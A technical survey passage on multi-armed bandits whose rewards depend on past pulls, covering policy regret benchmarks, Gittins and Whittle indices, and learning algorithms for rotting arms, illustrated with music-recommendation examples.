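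Complete policy regret requires stronger assumptions, as two examples in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) show. In the first, a fair coin toss in each round decides which of two arms gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Over T rounds, the best sequence in hindsight collects T, but any learner's expected total is only T/2. This happens even though past actions have no effect on rewards, so the rules that determine rewards must also stay the same over time.

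Even when the reward rules are fixed and depend only on recent actions, a learner can fall far behind the best sequence of actions. In the second example, an arm gives a reward only if the preceding $m-1$ actions match a secret code. With two arms and $m = 20$, there are 524,288 possible codes. A learner gets no reward until it finds the right one, while the best sequence repeats that code and gets a reward of 1 at least once every 20 rounds.

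Tallying bandits exclude such locks by assuming that the expected reward of arm $i$ is an unknown function $h_i(y)$ of how many times $y$ the learner has pulled it in the last $m$ rounds. This is the window count from the earlier table of reward states, except that it includes the current pull, so $y$ runs from 1 to $m$ and $m = 1$ gives the standard bandit problem. With ten arms and $m = 5$, the learner has to estimate only 50 values.

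Constant actions can be a very weak benchmark in this model. Suppose each of two songs gives a reward of 1 if the service has played it once in the last two rounds, and 0 if it has played it twice. Repeating either song gives a total reward of 1, while alternating gives T. The repeating policy therefore has zero policy regret against constant actions but a complete policy regret of T − 1. Malik and colleagues say its external regret is also zero, but under their own definition it is T − 1, because the other song would have given a reward of 1 in every round.

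A simple learner could estimate all the $h_i(y)$ first and then follow the best schedule for those estimates, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Malik and colleagues improve on this by testing and eliminating whole schedules. They consider only schedules that repeat every $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, for example every 100 rounds when $T = 10{,}000$. One such schedule repeats the stretch of $\sqrt{T}$ rounds in which the best sequence has its highest average reward. This schedule is nearly optimal because only the first $m-1$ rounds of each repetition can have different rewards from the original stretch, which lowers the total reward by at most $(m-1)\sqrt{T}$.

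With ten arms there are $10^{100}$ such schedules, far too many to test one by one. But the average reward of every schedule is a sum of the same $mK$ numbers $h_i(y)$, each weighted by how often its combination of arm and count occurs. For each combination, the algorithm finds the remaining schedule in which it occurs most often and plays that schedule for several periods. It ignores the first half of these periods, so that older pulls drop out of the window, and uses the second half to estimate $h_i(y)$. It then estimates the average reward of every remaining schedule, discards those that are clearly worse than the best, and repeats the process with twice as many periods. Exploration loses less reward over time because the algorithm plays only schedules that still look good.

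The algorithm's complete policy regret is of order $mK\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{mKT}$, because some tallying problems are at least as hard as finding the best of about $mK$ ordinary arms. With ten arms and $m = 5$, the two rates differ by a factor of about 7. The proven upper bound also has a constant of 1,200, so even without the logarithmic factors it exceeds $T$ in this example until $T$ reaches 3.6 billion rounds. The algorithm also has to know $m$, and Malik and colleagues have no efficient way to run it, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest for now.

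Liu and Jia also compare with the best sequence, and their algorithm is given the rule by which past actions change the rewards. Memory adds a term to their regret instead of multiplying it, because the algorithm changes its plan only when the data have become substantially more informative. For $d$ unknown parameters, this happens on the order of $d\log T$ times. Any two histories become equivalent after the same $m$ actions, so each change of plan adds at most an amount proportional to $m$ to the regret. The blocking method, by contrast, chooses a new arm about $T^{2/3}$ times. Liu and Jia also prove a lower bound that matches their guarantee up to logarithmic factors.

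A plain count gives a play from $m-1$ rounds ago the same weight as one from the previous round. *Weighted Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Igoe and colleagues, 2023) gives recent plays more weight, which is more realistic but makes the problem much harder to learn. A weighted count can take about $2^m$ different values, and even with two arms, complete policy regret on some problems must be at least of order $\min(2^m,T)/m$, up to logarithmic factors.

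They recover a good guarantee by assuming that one arm, after $m$ pulls in a row, does at least as well as anything else the learner could do. Their example is darts players, whose first throw after a break is less accurate than the following ones. The learner then only has to let each arm warm up before measuring it, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT} + (m+M)K$ up to logarithms, where $M$ is a known upper limit on $m$. The best constant action is nearly as good as the best sequence, so the two kinds of policy regret are nearly equal. The assumption is plausible for skills, but it excludes song C and other cases in which people enjoy an item more after a rest.

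### Greedy, lookahead and approximate benchmarks

Finding the best sequence can be too hard even when the reward functions are known. One cheaper benchmark is a greedy policy with full knowledge of the current rewards. Depending on the dynamics, it may be optimal or far from it. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, use two results for arms whose rewards never rise. The greedy policy is optimal if all arms decline only with their own pulls, and also if all arms decline only with time. (For the first case, *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) accordingly measures regret against the best allocation of pulls.)

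Combining the two kinds of decline changes this. Suppose an album gives a reward of 1 for each of its first ten plays and 0 after that, while a news programme gives 0.5 per play during the first ten rounds and 0 after that. Over 20 rounds, the greedy policy plays the album first and collects 10. Playing the news for ten rounds and then the album collects 15. Seznec and colleagues prove that the greedy policy can lose at least T/4 in this way, and that every learner loses at least T/8 in some such problem. The learner can't know that the album will wear out until it does, and if it never does, playing the news first loses reward.

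*Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) distinguishes two versions of the greedy benchmark for arms whose rewards depend on the time since their last pull. The first compares the learner with a greedy policy run from the start. That policy may reach very different states from the learner's, so one early mistake can add a lot of regret. The second, instantaneous regret, compares the learner's reward in each round with the highest reward available in the learner's current state. It resembles external regret, except that the best arm can differ from round to round, and it has the same weakness. Always playing A has zero instantaneous regret, while alternating between C and D has an instantaneous regret of 4.

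Their lookahead regret lies between the greedy benchmark and the complete one. Every $d$ rounds, one takes the learner's current state $s$ and finds $V_d(s)$, the highest total reward that any sequence of $d$ pulls could collect from there. The regret is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{T/d-1}\Big[V_d(s_{jd+1}) - \text{reward collected in rounds } jd+1 \text{ to } (j+1)d\Big].$$

With $d = 1$ this is instantaneous regret, and with $d = T$ it is complete policy regret. The choice of $d$ matters for an acquired taste because a lookahead has to be longer than the time an investment takes to pay off. If the service always plays A, its lookahead regret is zero for every $d$ up to 9. With $d = 10$ it is 0.5 per block, or 1 over the 20 rounds, and it reaches 5.5 only with $d = 20$.

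For arms that recover with rest, a moderate lookahead can be enough. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder prove a bound for the case in which every arm stops changing after $z$ idle rounds and the best stationary policy repeats itself every $p$ rounds. If $z = p = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the best policy with a lookahead of 100 rounds collects at least 89% of the best stationary policy's reward. With ten arms, however, a lookahead of 100 has $10^{100}$ possible sequences, which is too many to search exhaustively, while a lookahead of five has 100,000. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder suggest looking just far enough ahead to include a peak of each recovery curve. If the curves are smooth and each arm appears at most once in a lookahead, their algorithms have lookahead regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms, averaged over an assumed distribution of curves.

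Another option is to lower the target to a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible reward and define regret as $\alpha\,\mathrm{OPT}$ minus the reward collected. This is useful when an efficient planner can guarantee only that fraction. In the first example with $\alpha = 0.6$, the target is 9.3, and always playing A has negative regret even though it collects less than two thirds of the best possible reward. A guarantee of this kind should therefore state its $\alpha$.

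In some bandit problems, a learner can guarantee only a fraction of the best possible reward. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier results, that linear policy regret is unavoidable in the worst case when arms improve with use. Researchers studying such arms use the competitive ratio, the best possible reward divided by the learner's. With $K$ arms, the worst-case ratio is of order $K$ for deterministic algorithms and about $\sqrt{K}$ for randomized ones. For 100 arms, that means roughly 1% and 10% of the best reward, ignoring constants and logarithms.

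### Matching the benchmark to the situation

For most services with returning users, complete policy regret is the natural goal, and the other benchmarks are compromises for when it is too hard to compute or learn. Every version of regret counts only the reward that the service records, so the best sequence in the first example plays B until the listener likes it, whether or not she would welcome that change. A designer can instead compare the service's behaviour with a set of acceptable recommendation patterns, as discussed later. A small regret also doesn't imply a large reward, because the benchmark itself may earn little.

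| Situation | Suitable benchmark | What a small regret shows | What it leaves open about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round brings a new visitor, so pulls do not affect later rewards | The best single arm | The learner mostly used the option with the highest average reward | Whether that option suits people whose tastes differ from the average |
| Effects fade within a known time, and the service has to settle on one option | Policy regret against constant actions | No single option used throughout would have earned much more | Whether she would have enjoyed a mixture more |
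| The service can vary order and spacing, and the effects have a simple structure | Complete policy regret | No other sequence would have earned much more | Whether the sequence changed her tastes, and whether the recorded reward reflects what is good for her |
| Arms recover within a known time, but the best sequence is too hard to compute | Lookahead regret with $d$ well above the recovery time | From the states it reached, the learner missed little within $d$ rounds | Whether earlier choices had already spoiled her enjoyment, and whether she would have come to like something that takes longer than $d$ rounds |
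| All arms decline only with their own pulls, or all only with time | A greedy policy run from the start with known rewards | The learner came close to the best possible total | Whether she is still enjoying herself, since the best remaining option may be poor |
| An efficient planner can guarantee only a fraction $\alpha$ of the best reward | Regret against $\alpha\,\mathrm{OPT}$ | The learner collected at least about that fraction | How much enjoyment she missed in the remaining share |

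## Computing the best policy when the dynamics are known

Suppose the service already knows how each arm reacts to a pull and wants to compute the best sequence of pulls. When arm $i$ is in state $x$, pulling it gives an expected reward $r_i(x)$ and moves it to its next state with known probabilities that depend only on $x$. The state can be, for example, the number of times the arm has been pulled.

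The classical theory maximises total discounted reward, in which a reward $t$ rounds from now is multiplied by $\beta^t$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\beta = 0.9$, a reward of 6 in every round is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 in total. The same formula gives the expected total reward from a listener who has a 10% chance of leaving after each track, whatever the service plays, and so hears ten tracks on average.

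### The Gittins index for rested arms

In an example with two rested arms and $\beta = 0.9$, arm A always gives a reward of 6, while arm B gives 0 on its first pull and 10 on every later one. The greedy policy always pulls A, for a total discounted reward of 60, while always pulling B yields 0 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 90.

With two arms, one can simply compare the totals. For many arms in many states, Gittins and Jones found a shortcut in the 1970s. They gave each arm a score that depends only on that arm, and proved that pulling the arm with the highest score is optimal. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, writes this score, the Gittins index, as

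$$G_i(x) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t r_i(x_t) \,\middle|\, x_0 = x\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t \,\middle|\, x_0 = x\right]}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the arm's state after $t$ pulls, and $\tau$ is a stopping time, a rule for when to leave the arm that uses only what has happened so far. The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to $\tau$, and the denominator is the expected discounted time. The index is therefore the highest discounted average reward per round that the arm can yield under any stopping time.

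For arm B, stopping after one pull gives a ratio of 0. Two pulls give 9/1.9 = 4.74, ten give 8.46, and never stopping gives 90/10 = 9. B's index is the largest of these ratios, 9, which is higher than A's index of 6. In general, B's index is $10\beta$, so a service should prefer A if its listeners leave soon enough that $\beta$ is below 0.6.

The table adds three more arms, again with $\beta = 0.9$.

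| Arm | Rewards, pull by pull | Best time to stop | Index before the first pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, … | Any | 6 |
| B | 0, 10, 10, … | Never | 9 |
| E | 0, and then 10 for ever or 0 for ever, with equal probability; the first pull reveals which | After the first pull if the rest is 0, otherwise never | 8.18 |
| F | 4, 10, 1, 1, … | After the second pull | 6.84 |
| G | 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, … | After the first pull | 7 |

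Arm E shows why the definition needs stopping times. A player who had to stay with it forever would average only 4.5 per round, but one who can leave after a bad result collects an expected 0.5 × 90 = 45 over an expected discounted time of 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, or 8.18 per round. If only A and E are available, the best policy tries E once and switches to A if the result is bad, for an expected total of 72.

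*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the index as a way of comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. A player would be indifferent between receiving 8.18 in every round and starting on E with the option of leaving later.

Arm G is a rotting arm. The ratio in the definition is a weighted average of present and later rewards, so if rewards can only fall, no stopping rule gives a higher ratio than stopping after one pull. The index then equals the current reward, and the greedy policy is optimal. This explains the result for rested rotting arms that Seznec and colleagues use to choose their benchmark.

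For a rising arm with a known reward curve it is best never to stop, and the index is the discounted average of all its future rewards. In the earlier example of an acquired taste, genre A always gives 0.5 and genre B starts at 0.1 and gains 0.1 with each play up to 1. B's index is 0.65 with $\beta = 0.9$ but only 0.45 with $\beta = 0.8$, so whether the investment pays depends on how long the listener is likely to stay. (If the service doesn't know the curves, it has to learn them while playing, which is a different problem for falling and for rising arms.)

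The theory also covers some kinds of learning. Suppose the listener finishes a track in each genre with a fixed but unknown probability, and that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. After $s$ finished tracks and $f$ skipped ones in a genre, the chance that she finishes the next is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. The pair $(s,f)$ can serve as the arm's state, because its transition probabilities are known.

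Weber's table of indices for $\beta = 0.9$ contains an instructive pair. A genre with one finish and two skips has an index of 0.5163, and a genre with five finishes and six skips has 0.5156. The service should play the first, although its chance of success is 0.40 against 0.46, because it knows less about that genre and can drop it if it does badly. (Weber reads these entries as two finishes with three skips and six with seven. On that reading some indices in the table would lie below the arm's expected reward, which is impossible.)

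### Why pulling the highest index is optimal

In Weber's proof, the player pays a charge for each pull. The fair charge for an arm is the highest charge per pull at which a player who can stop at any time can still break even, and it equals the Gittins index. The fair charge for arm F is 6.84. The player loses 2.84 on the first pull and gains 3.16 on the second, which discounting reduces to 2.84. After that the arm gives a reward of only 1 per pull, so she would stop.

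Now suppose the fee drops just enough to keep her playing whenever she would otherwise stop. F's fees are then 6.84, 6.84, 1, 1 and so on. This fee, called the prevailing charge, is the lowest index the arm has had so far, so it never rises. The proof has three steps.

1. If the player pays the prevailing charge for every pull, no policy gives her an expected profit. She can at best break even on each arm, and pausing an arm halfway through a stretch such as F's first two pulls only delays the gain that should make up for the loss. Her expected discounted reward is therefore at most the expected discounted charges she pays.
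2. Each arm's charges form a sequence that never rises and that doesn't depend on when she plays the arm, because a rested arm stays as it is while idle. She can only decide how to merge the sequences. Early payments count most, so the total is largest if she always pays the highest available charge. In Weber's example, charges of 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3, … and 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2, … merge into 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, ….
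3. The index policy merges them in exactly this order. It also never leaves an arm in the middle of a stretch, so it breaks even, and its reward equals the charges it pays.

A policy can earn at most what it pays in charges, and no policy pays more than the index policy, so the index policy is optimal. With A and F, the index policy pulls F twice and then A forever. It earns 4 + 9 + 48.6 = 61.6, equal to the charges it pays, while the greedy policy earns 60.

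### Where the theorem fails

Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem "rather fragile", and small changes to the examples show why.

An index policy can miss the best plan when playing one arm changes the rewards of another. Suppose arm B's investment is a separate arm, an introductory podcast that always pays 0, and the other arm is a symphony that pays 2 until the listener has heard the podcast and 10 afterwards. An index policy scores each arm separately, giving the podcast 0 and the symphony 2, so it stays with arm A and earns 60. Playing the podcast once and then the symphony earns 90. Information can also link arms, for example when a listener's reaction to one jazz album is evidence about her reaction to another.

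Switching costs also link the arms, since the cost of a pull depends on which arm was pulled last. Glazebrook, Ruiz-Hernandez and Kirkbride (2006), in *Some Indexable Families of Restless Bandit Problems*, cite a proof by Banks and Sundaram that even very simple problems with switching costs can lack an optimal index policy.

Scoring each piece separately can also fail when there is a fixed last round. Suppose there are four rounds without discounting. A long piece yields 18 only at its fourth pull, and a short piece yields 10 only at its second. If the service has the long piece and one short piece, it must start with the long one to earn the maximum of 18. If it has the long piece and two short pieces, it must start with a short one to earn the maximum of 20. No score that depends only on a piece's own state and the number of rounds left can rank the long and short pieces correctly in both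 cases. With discounting over an infinite horizon, the pieces don't have to fit before a deadline.

The theorem also fails if an arm changes while idle. The second step of the proof no longer holds, because the arm's future charges depend on when the player returns to it. Most forms of boredom and recovery involve such changes.

### A subsidy for resting

Song C from the earlier example is such an arm. It pays 1 if the service did not play it in the previous round and 0.4 if it did. In 1988 Whittle proposed an index for restless arms that puts a price on rest. Take one arm alone, and suppose the service receives a subsidy $\lambda$ in every round in which it rests the arm. For song C, three policies can be best in terms of average reward per round:

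| Policy | Average per round | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.4 | $\lambda \le -0.2$ |
| Play when fresh, rest otherwise | $(1+\lambda)/2$ | $-0.2 \le \lambda \le 1$ |
| Always rest | $\lambda$ | $\lambda \ge 1$ |

The Whittle index of a state is the subsidy at which playing and resting are equally good. For song C, it is 1 when the song is fresh and −0.2 when the service has just played it. The second value is negative because a repeat gains 0.4 now but lowers the next round's reward from 1 to 0.4. The filler track D always gives a reward of 0 and has an index of 0. Choosing the higher index therefore alternates between C and D, which is optimal here and averages 0.5 per round, compared with 0.4 for the greedy policy.

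The subsidy comes from a relaxation of the full problem. Suppose there are $K$ arms and the service must pull exactly $M$ of them in each round. Whittle required only that it pull $M$ on average. Putting a price $\lambda$ on this weaker constraint turns the problem into one of maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} E\big[\,r_i(x_i,a_i) + \lambda(1-a_i)\,\big],$$

up to a constant, where $a_i$ is 1 if the service pulls arm $i$ and 0 if it rests it. This is a sum of separate problems, one per arm. It is optimal to pull the arms whose index is above the price, and the right price makes the average number of pulls equal to $M$. In the original problem, Whittle's heuristic pulls the $M$ arms with the highest indices. For rested arms under discounting his index is the same as Gittins's.

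The relaxed problem also gives an upper bound on the reward of any policy, which helps in judging a heuristic when nobody can compute the optimum. But the bound may not be achievable. Suppose one song gives a reward of 1 after at least one round of rest, another gives 1 after at least two, and both give 0 otherwise. If the service is limited to one pull per round only on average, it can play the first song every second round and the second every third, for an average reward of 5/6 per round. With a single slot in each round, it can't follow both schedules because they sometimes call for both songs in the same round, and the best average it can achieve is 3/4.

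### Indexability

The index makes sense only if the arm is indexable, meaning that the set of states in which resting is optimal only grows as the subsidy $\lambda$ rises. Indexability can fail when pulling now makes more rest possible later.

For example, suppose a customer sends a firm a question, and $\beta = 0.9$. If the firm answers at once, it earns nothing and she never needs attention again. If it lets her wait, she moves to a contract that pays 1 in every round with attention and costs 100 in every round without. With no subsidy, waiting is worth 9 and answering is worth 0, so the firm should wait. With a subsidy of 2 for each round without attention, answering is worth 18, because every later round earns the subsidy, while waiting is worth 2 + 9 = 11. Raising the subsidy for rounds without attention has made it optimal to give attention now, so no single number can serve as the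 index of this state.

Glazebrook and colleagues note that indexability is typically very hard to prove, but Akbarzadeh and Mahajan (2020), in *Restless bandits*, give two sufficient conditions that are easy to check under discounting. One is a discount factor of at most 0.5, which gives future rewards too little weight for most services. The other is that a pull resets the arm in the same way whatever its state. This covers every arm whose state is the time since its last pull, whatever the shape of its recovery curve. It doesn't cover the window count or the decaying stock, because their state after a pull still depends on earlier pulls. Glazebrook and colleagues analyse one class of arms that deplete with use and recover at a cost while idle.

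### How good is the Whittle policy?

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that restless bandits are PSPACE-hard, which they regarded as much stronger evidence of intractability than the usual proof of NP-hardness. Their result concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so it does not rule out good approximations or easy special cases such as song C. For example, Niño-Mora describes an algorithm by Guha and colleagues that guarantees nearly half of the best average reward for one class of restless arms.

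The main theoretical support for Whittle's policy concerns large numbers of arms. In *On an index policy for restless bandits*, Weber and Weiss (1990) proved that the best achievable reward per arm approaches the relaxed bound as $K$ and $M$ grow with $M/K$ fixed. For example, with six copies of each of the two songs that collided and six slots per round, the service can stagger the copies so that three of the first song and two of the second are due in every round. It then earns 5/6 per slot, with the spare slot left for filler.

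In a large population of arms, the share in each state changes almost deterministically, so a differential equation can describe it. Weber and Weiss proved that Whittle's policy is asymptotically optimal if the arms are indexable and these shares settle at the same equilibrium from every starting point. Otherwise, the shares may keep cycling and the policy can permanently fall short of the bound.

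The known shortfalls of Whittle's policy are tiny. *Bandit Processes and Index Policies* (Weber, 2013) gives an example of an indexable arm with four states for which the relaxed bound is 10 per arm and Whittle's policy gets 9.9993. Weber and Weiss's numerical work suggested that such counterexamples are extremely rare.

Newer policies avoid the stability condition. In *Unichain and Aperiodicity are Sufficient for Asymptotic Optimality of Average-Reward Restless Bandits*, Hong, Xie and colleagues (2024) assume only that an arm can't get stuck in different sets of states depending on where it started, and that its returns to a state aren't restricted to fixed intervals. The second assumption is worth checking in models of recovery, because a song that the service plays every other round is fresh only every other round. *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless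 Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (2024) gives a policy whose gap to the optimum shrinks exponentially as the number of arms grows.

These theorems suit an app that decides each day which 1,000 of its 10,000 users should get a notification, with the users as arms. They guarantee little for a service that plays one track at a time to one person, where $M$ is 1 and $K$ may be ten. The evidence for small problems is numerical. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan found Whittle's policy comparable to the optimal one in small models and considerably better than the greedy policy in larger ones. Glazebrook and colleagues report very strong performance in 8,000 machine-maintenance problems and 11,000 problems with switching costs. None of these tests used arms fitted to people's enjoyment, so a designer with a small problem should compute the optimal policy for a few typical cases and compare Whittle's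 policy with it.

### Computing indices and learning the dynamics

The practical advantage of an index is that one can compute it for each arm separately, without going through the joint states of all the arms.

*Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* describes a simple method, due to Katehakis and Veinott, for computing the Gittins index. To find the index of state $x$, one solves a single-arm problem in which the player can, in every round, either continue from the current state or restart from $x$. The index is the value of this problem at $x$ multiplied by $1-\beta$. For arm B, the player never restarts, the value is 90, and the index is 9. For arm G, she restarts after every pull, the value is 70, and the index is 7.

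This requires a separate calculation for every state. The algorithm in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) computes the indices of all states together and can also test whether the arm is indexable. With the test included, it took less than a second for 1,000 states and less than ten minutes for 15,000. The indices are therefore practical to compute for discrete states, such as pull counts up to some maximum. A decaying stock can take a continuum of values, and Scully and Terenin consider computing Gittins indices for continuous states a significant open problem. The stock can be rounded to a grid, which introduces an approximation error.

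If the transition probabilities are unknown, the service has to estimate them or learn the indices directly. Niño-Mora's review, which covers work up to 2023, describes several methods based on Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state from experience. Some of these methods provably converge to the performance of Whittle's policy with known parameters. However, Whittle's policy may be suboptimal, and convergence doesn't show how much reward the service loses while it learns.

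Regret bounds address the second point, but they need a benchmark, and for restless arms the optimal policy is usually unavailable. Researchers therefore often measure regret against a simpler policy that knows the parameters, which Niño-Mora calls weak regret. He lists several algorithms whose regret grows logarithmically in $T$ under suitable assumptions, and a more general bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. The value of these bounds depends on the simpler policy, since always playing song C has no regret against the best single arm.

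More recent work also allows the dynamics to drift. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) estimates the transition probabilities from a window of recent data, recomputes the indices, and measures regret against the relaxed problem. A short window contains too few observations of each state and action, while a long one includes data from before the dynamics changed.

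## Learning when each use lowers an arm's reward

To compute an index, a service has to know how each arm reacts to a pull. Usually it has to learn this while it plays. One of the easier cases is when a pull can only make an arm worse. Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), in *Rotting Bandits*, gave this model its name. They had in mind advertisements that lose their effect on people who keep seeing them, and crowdsourcing workers who get bored with transcribing licence plates. The $n$-th pull of arm $i$ gives an expected reward of $\mu_i(n)$, where

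$$\mu_i(1)\ge\mu_i(2)\ge\mu_i(3)\ge\dots$$

The learner doesn't know these numbers and sees each reward with noise. The arms are rested, so an arm moves along its sequence only when the learner uses it.

### Why the greedy policy is optimal

Suppose there are six rounds and two arms. Successive pulls of arm A give rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, while each pull of arm B gives 0.5. Pulling only A or only B gives a total of 3.0. A greedy policy that is given these rewards in advance pulls A three times for 2.4, switches to B because A's next reward would be only 0.4, and finishes with 3.9.

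No policy can collect more reward than the greedy one. The total reward depends only on how often a policy pulls each arm. A policy therefore takes six numbers from two lists of successive rewards, one for each arm, starting from the top of each list. Since neither list rises, the six largest numbers (1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and three 0.5s) are at the top, and the greedy policy collects these.

Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016), in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, prove the general case by induction. In essence, the proof starts from the first round in which a plan departs from the greedy policy. If the plan pulls the greedy arm later, moving that pull forward doesn't change the total. If it doesn't, replacing its last pull with a pull of the greedy arm can't lower the total, because no later reward exceeds the best one available in that round. Repeating these steps turns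 any plan into the greedy one without losing reward.

The two cases need separate treatment. Levine and colleagues' conclusion is correct, but their written proof always inserts the greedy arm and drops the last pull. This can lower the total reward. For example, it would turn the plan B, A, A, A, B, B, worth 3.9, into A, B, A, A, A, B, worth 3.8.

The greedy policy doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so the same policy is optimal for every horizon. Regret for rested rotting arms compares the learner with this policy, so it is complete policy regret.

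### Learning from exact rewards

If the learner sees rewards without noise, a simple algorithm from Heidari and colleagues is enough. It pulls every arm once, then always pulls the arm whose most recent reward was highest. In the example, it pulls A, B, A, A, A, B and collects 3.8. It loses 0.1 because it must pull A a fourth time to discover that A's reward has fallen below B's.

The algorithm wastes at most one pull per arm in this way, so if rewards are between 0 and 1, its regret is at most K, however many rounds there are. Regret of roughly this size is unavoidable. Suppose nine of ten arms give a reward of 1 on their first pull and 0 afterwards, while the tenth always gives 1. The learner can identify the tenth arm only by pulling arms a second time, and on average it wastes 4.5 pulls before finding it.

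When rewards are noisy, the most recent one is a poor estimate of an arm's current average reward. If a listener finishes 90% of jazz tracks, a learner that uses only the latest reward will estimate jazz's reward as zero after a single skip. The learner has to average several rewards, but the older ones may come from a time when the listener liked jazz more.

### Averaging over a fixed window

Levine and colleagues' sliding-window average algorithm first pulls every arm $M$ times in turn, and then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward over its last $M$ pulls.

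A longer window reduces noise but delays detecting a drop in reward. After a sudden drop, the learner may pull an arm about $M$ more times before the old rewards have left the window, which can add about $KM$ to the regret over all arms. Noise causes errors of order $1/\sqrt{M}$ in the averages, which can add about $T/\sqrt{M}$ over all rounds. These two amounts balance when $M$ is of order $(T/K)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the window is about 100 pulls and the regret is of order 1,000.

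In one of their simulations, one arm's mean reward was always 0.5, and another's was 1 for its first 7,500 pulls and 0.4 afterwards. Their algorithm had lower regret than three standard algorithms in all 100 runs of 30,000 rounds. The second arm's overall average would take another 37,500 pulls to fall to 0.5, which explains why an algorithm that averages all past rewards does badly here.

The service can learn faster if it knows which shapes the decline can take. Levine and colleagues consider a finite list of candidate curves that all fall to zero. For each arm, their algorithm picks the curve whose predicted total is closest to the arm's total reward so far, then pulls the arm with the highest predicted next reward. If the curves differ enough, the expected regret tends to zero as T grows. In *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB*, Ishikawa, Loyola and colleagues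 (2026) assume exponential decline when choosing among prompts that ask a language model to revise its own text. They estimate the rate of decline from each prompt's features, which gives them an initial estimate for new prompts, and they criticise the sliding-window method for its long opening phase. Such models may assume the wrong curve, for example if the decline is sudden.

### Choosing the window from the data

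*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* removes the fixed window. Its algorithm, called FEWA (filtering on expanding window average), uses the margin

$$c(h)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\ln t}{h}},$$

where $h$ is the number of recent rewards in an average, $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\alpha$ is a constant that controls how cautious the algorithm is. After pulling every arm once, it does the following in each round $t$:

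1. It starts with all arms and $h=1$.
2. It compares the averages of each arm's last $h$ rewards and removes every arm whose average is more than $2c(h)$ below the highest.
3. It raises $h$ by one and repeats the comparison among the remaining arms, until one of them has no more than $h$ pulls in total. It then pulls that arm.

Short windows can detect large recent drops in reward, while longer windows detect smaller differences. Every round starts by comparing all the arms again, so an arm ruled out earlier can be chosen again once the rewards of the others have fallen.

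FEWA's regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, that is 316 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best worst-case rate for arms that never change is also $\sqrt{KT}$, so the decline makes the worst case harder by at most a logarithmic factor. Whether that factor is necessary was left as an open problem.

### Why recent rewards are optimistic

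Apart from noise, the average of a rotting arm's last $h$ rewards is never lower than the expected reward of its next pull, because the arm's expected reward never rises with use. If the average is too high, the learner may pull the arm again, and the new reward helps to correct the estimate. An underestimate would be more harmful, because the learner might stop pulling a good arm and never collect the data needed to discover the mistake.

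So with high probability, whenever FEWA chooses an arm, the average expected reward of its last $h$ pulls is at most $4c(h)$ below the best expected reward now available, for every $h$ up to the number of times the arm has been pulled.

Suppose the learner has pulled jazz $h$ times more than the greedy policy would have. The average shortfall of these surplus pulls, which are its last $h$ jazz pulls, is at most of order $1/\sqrt{h}$. Their total shortfall is therefore at most about $h\times 1/\sqrt{h}=\sqrt{h}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, or at most on the order of 10 for a hundred surplus pulls. The pulls the learner should have made instead lie further down the other arms' lists, so none of them is worth more than the best reward now available.

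The arms have at most $T$ surplus pulls in total. The sum of the square roots is largest if the $K$ arms share these equally, which gives $K\sqrt{T/K}=\sqrt{KT}$. The same calculation works for arms with fixed means. The only extra loss comes from each arm's last surplus pull, which may reveal a sudden drop that the learner could not have predicted from earlier rewards. As in the case without noise, this adds at most about one large loss per arm.

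### RAW-UCB

Seznec and colleagues turn the same idea into a simpler rule called RAW-UCB (rotting adaptive window upper confidence bound). It gives each arm the score

$$\min_{h\le n_i}\big[\text{average of the last } h \text{ rewards}+c(h)\big],$$

where $n_i$ is the arm's number of pulls, and pulls the arm with the highest score. Since old rewards are optimistic, the expression in brackets is an upper confidence bound on the next reward for every window. The algorithm can therefore use the lowest of these bounds.

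Suppose that by round 1,000 the service has played 200 jazz tracks and 300 folk tracks. The listener finished 90% of the first 160 jazz tracks but 30% of the last 40, with the finished tracks spread evenly within each group. She finished folk tracks at a steady rate of 60%. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=1.4$, the bounds are as follows.

| Genre and window | Average | Added margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
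| Jazz, last 10 plays | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Jazz, last 40 plays | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Jazz, all 200 plays | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Folk, all 300 plays | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

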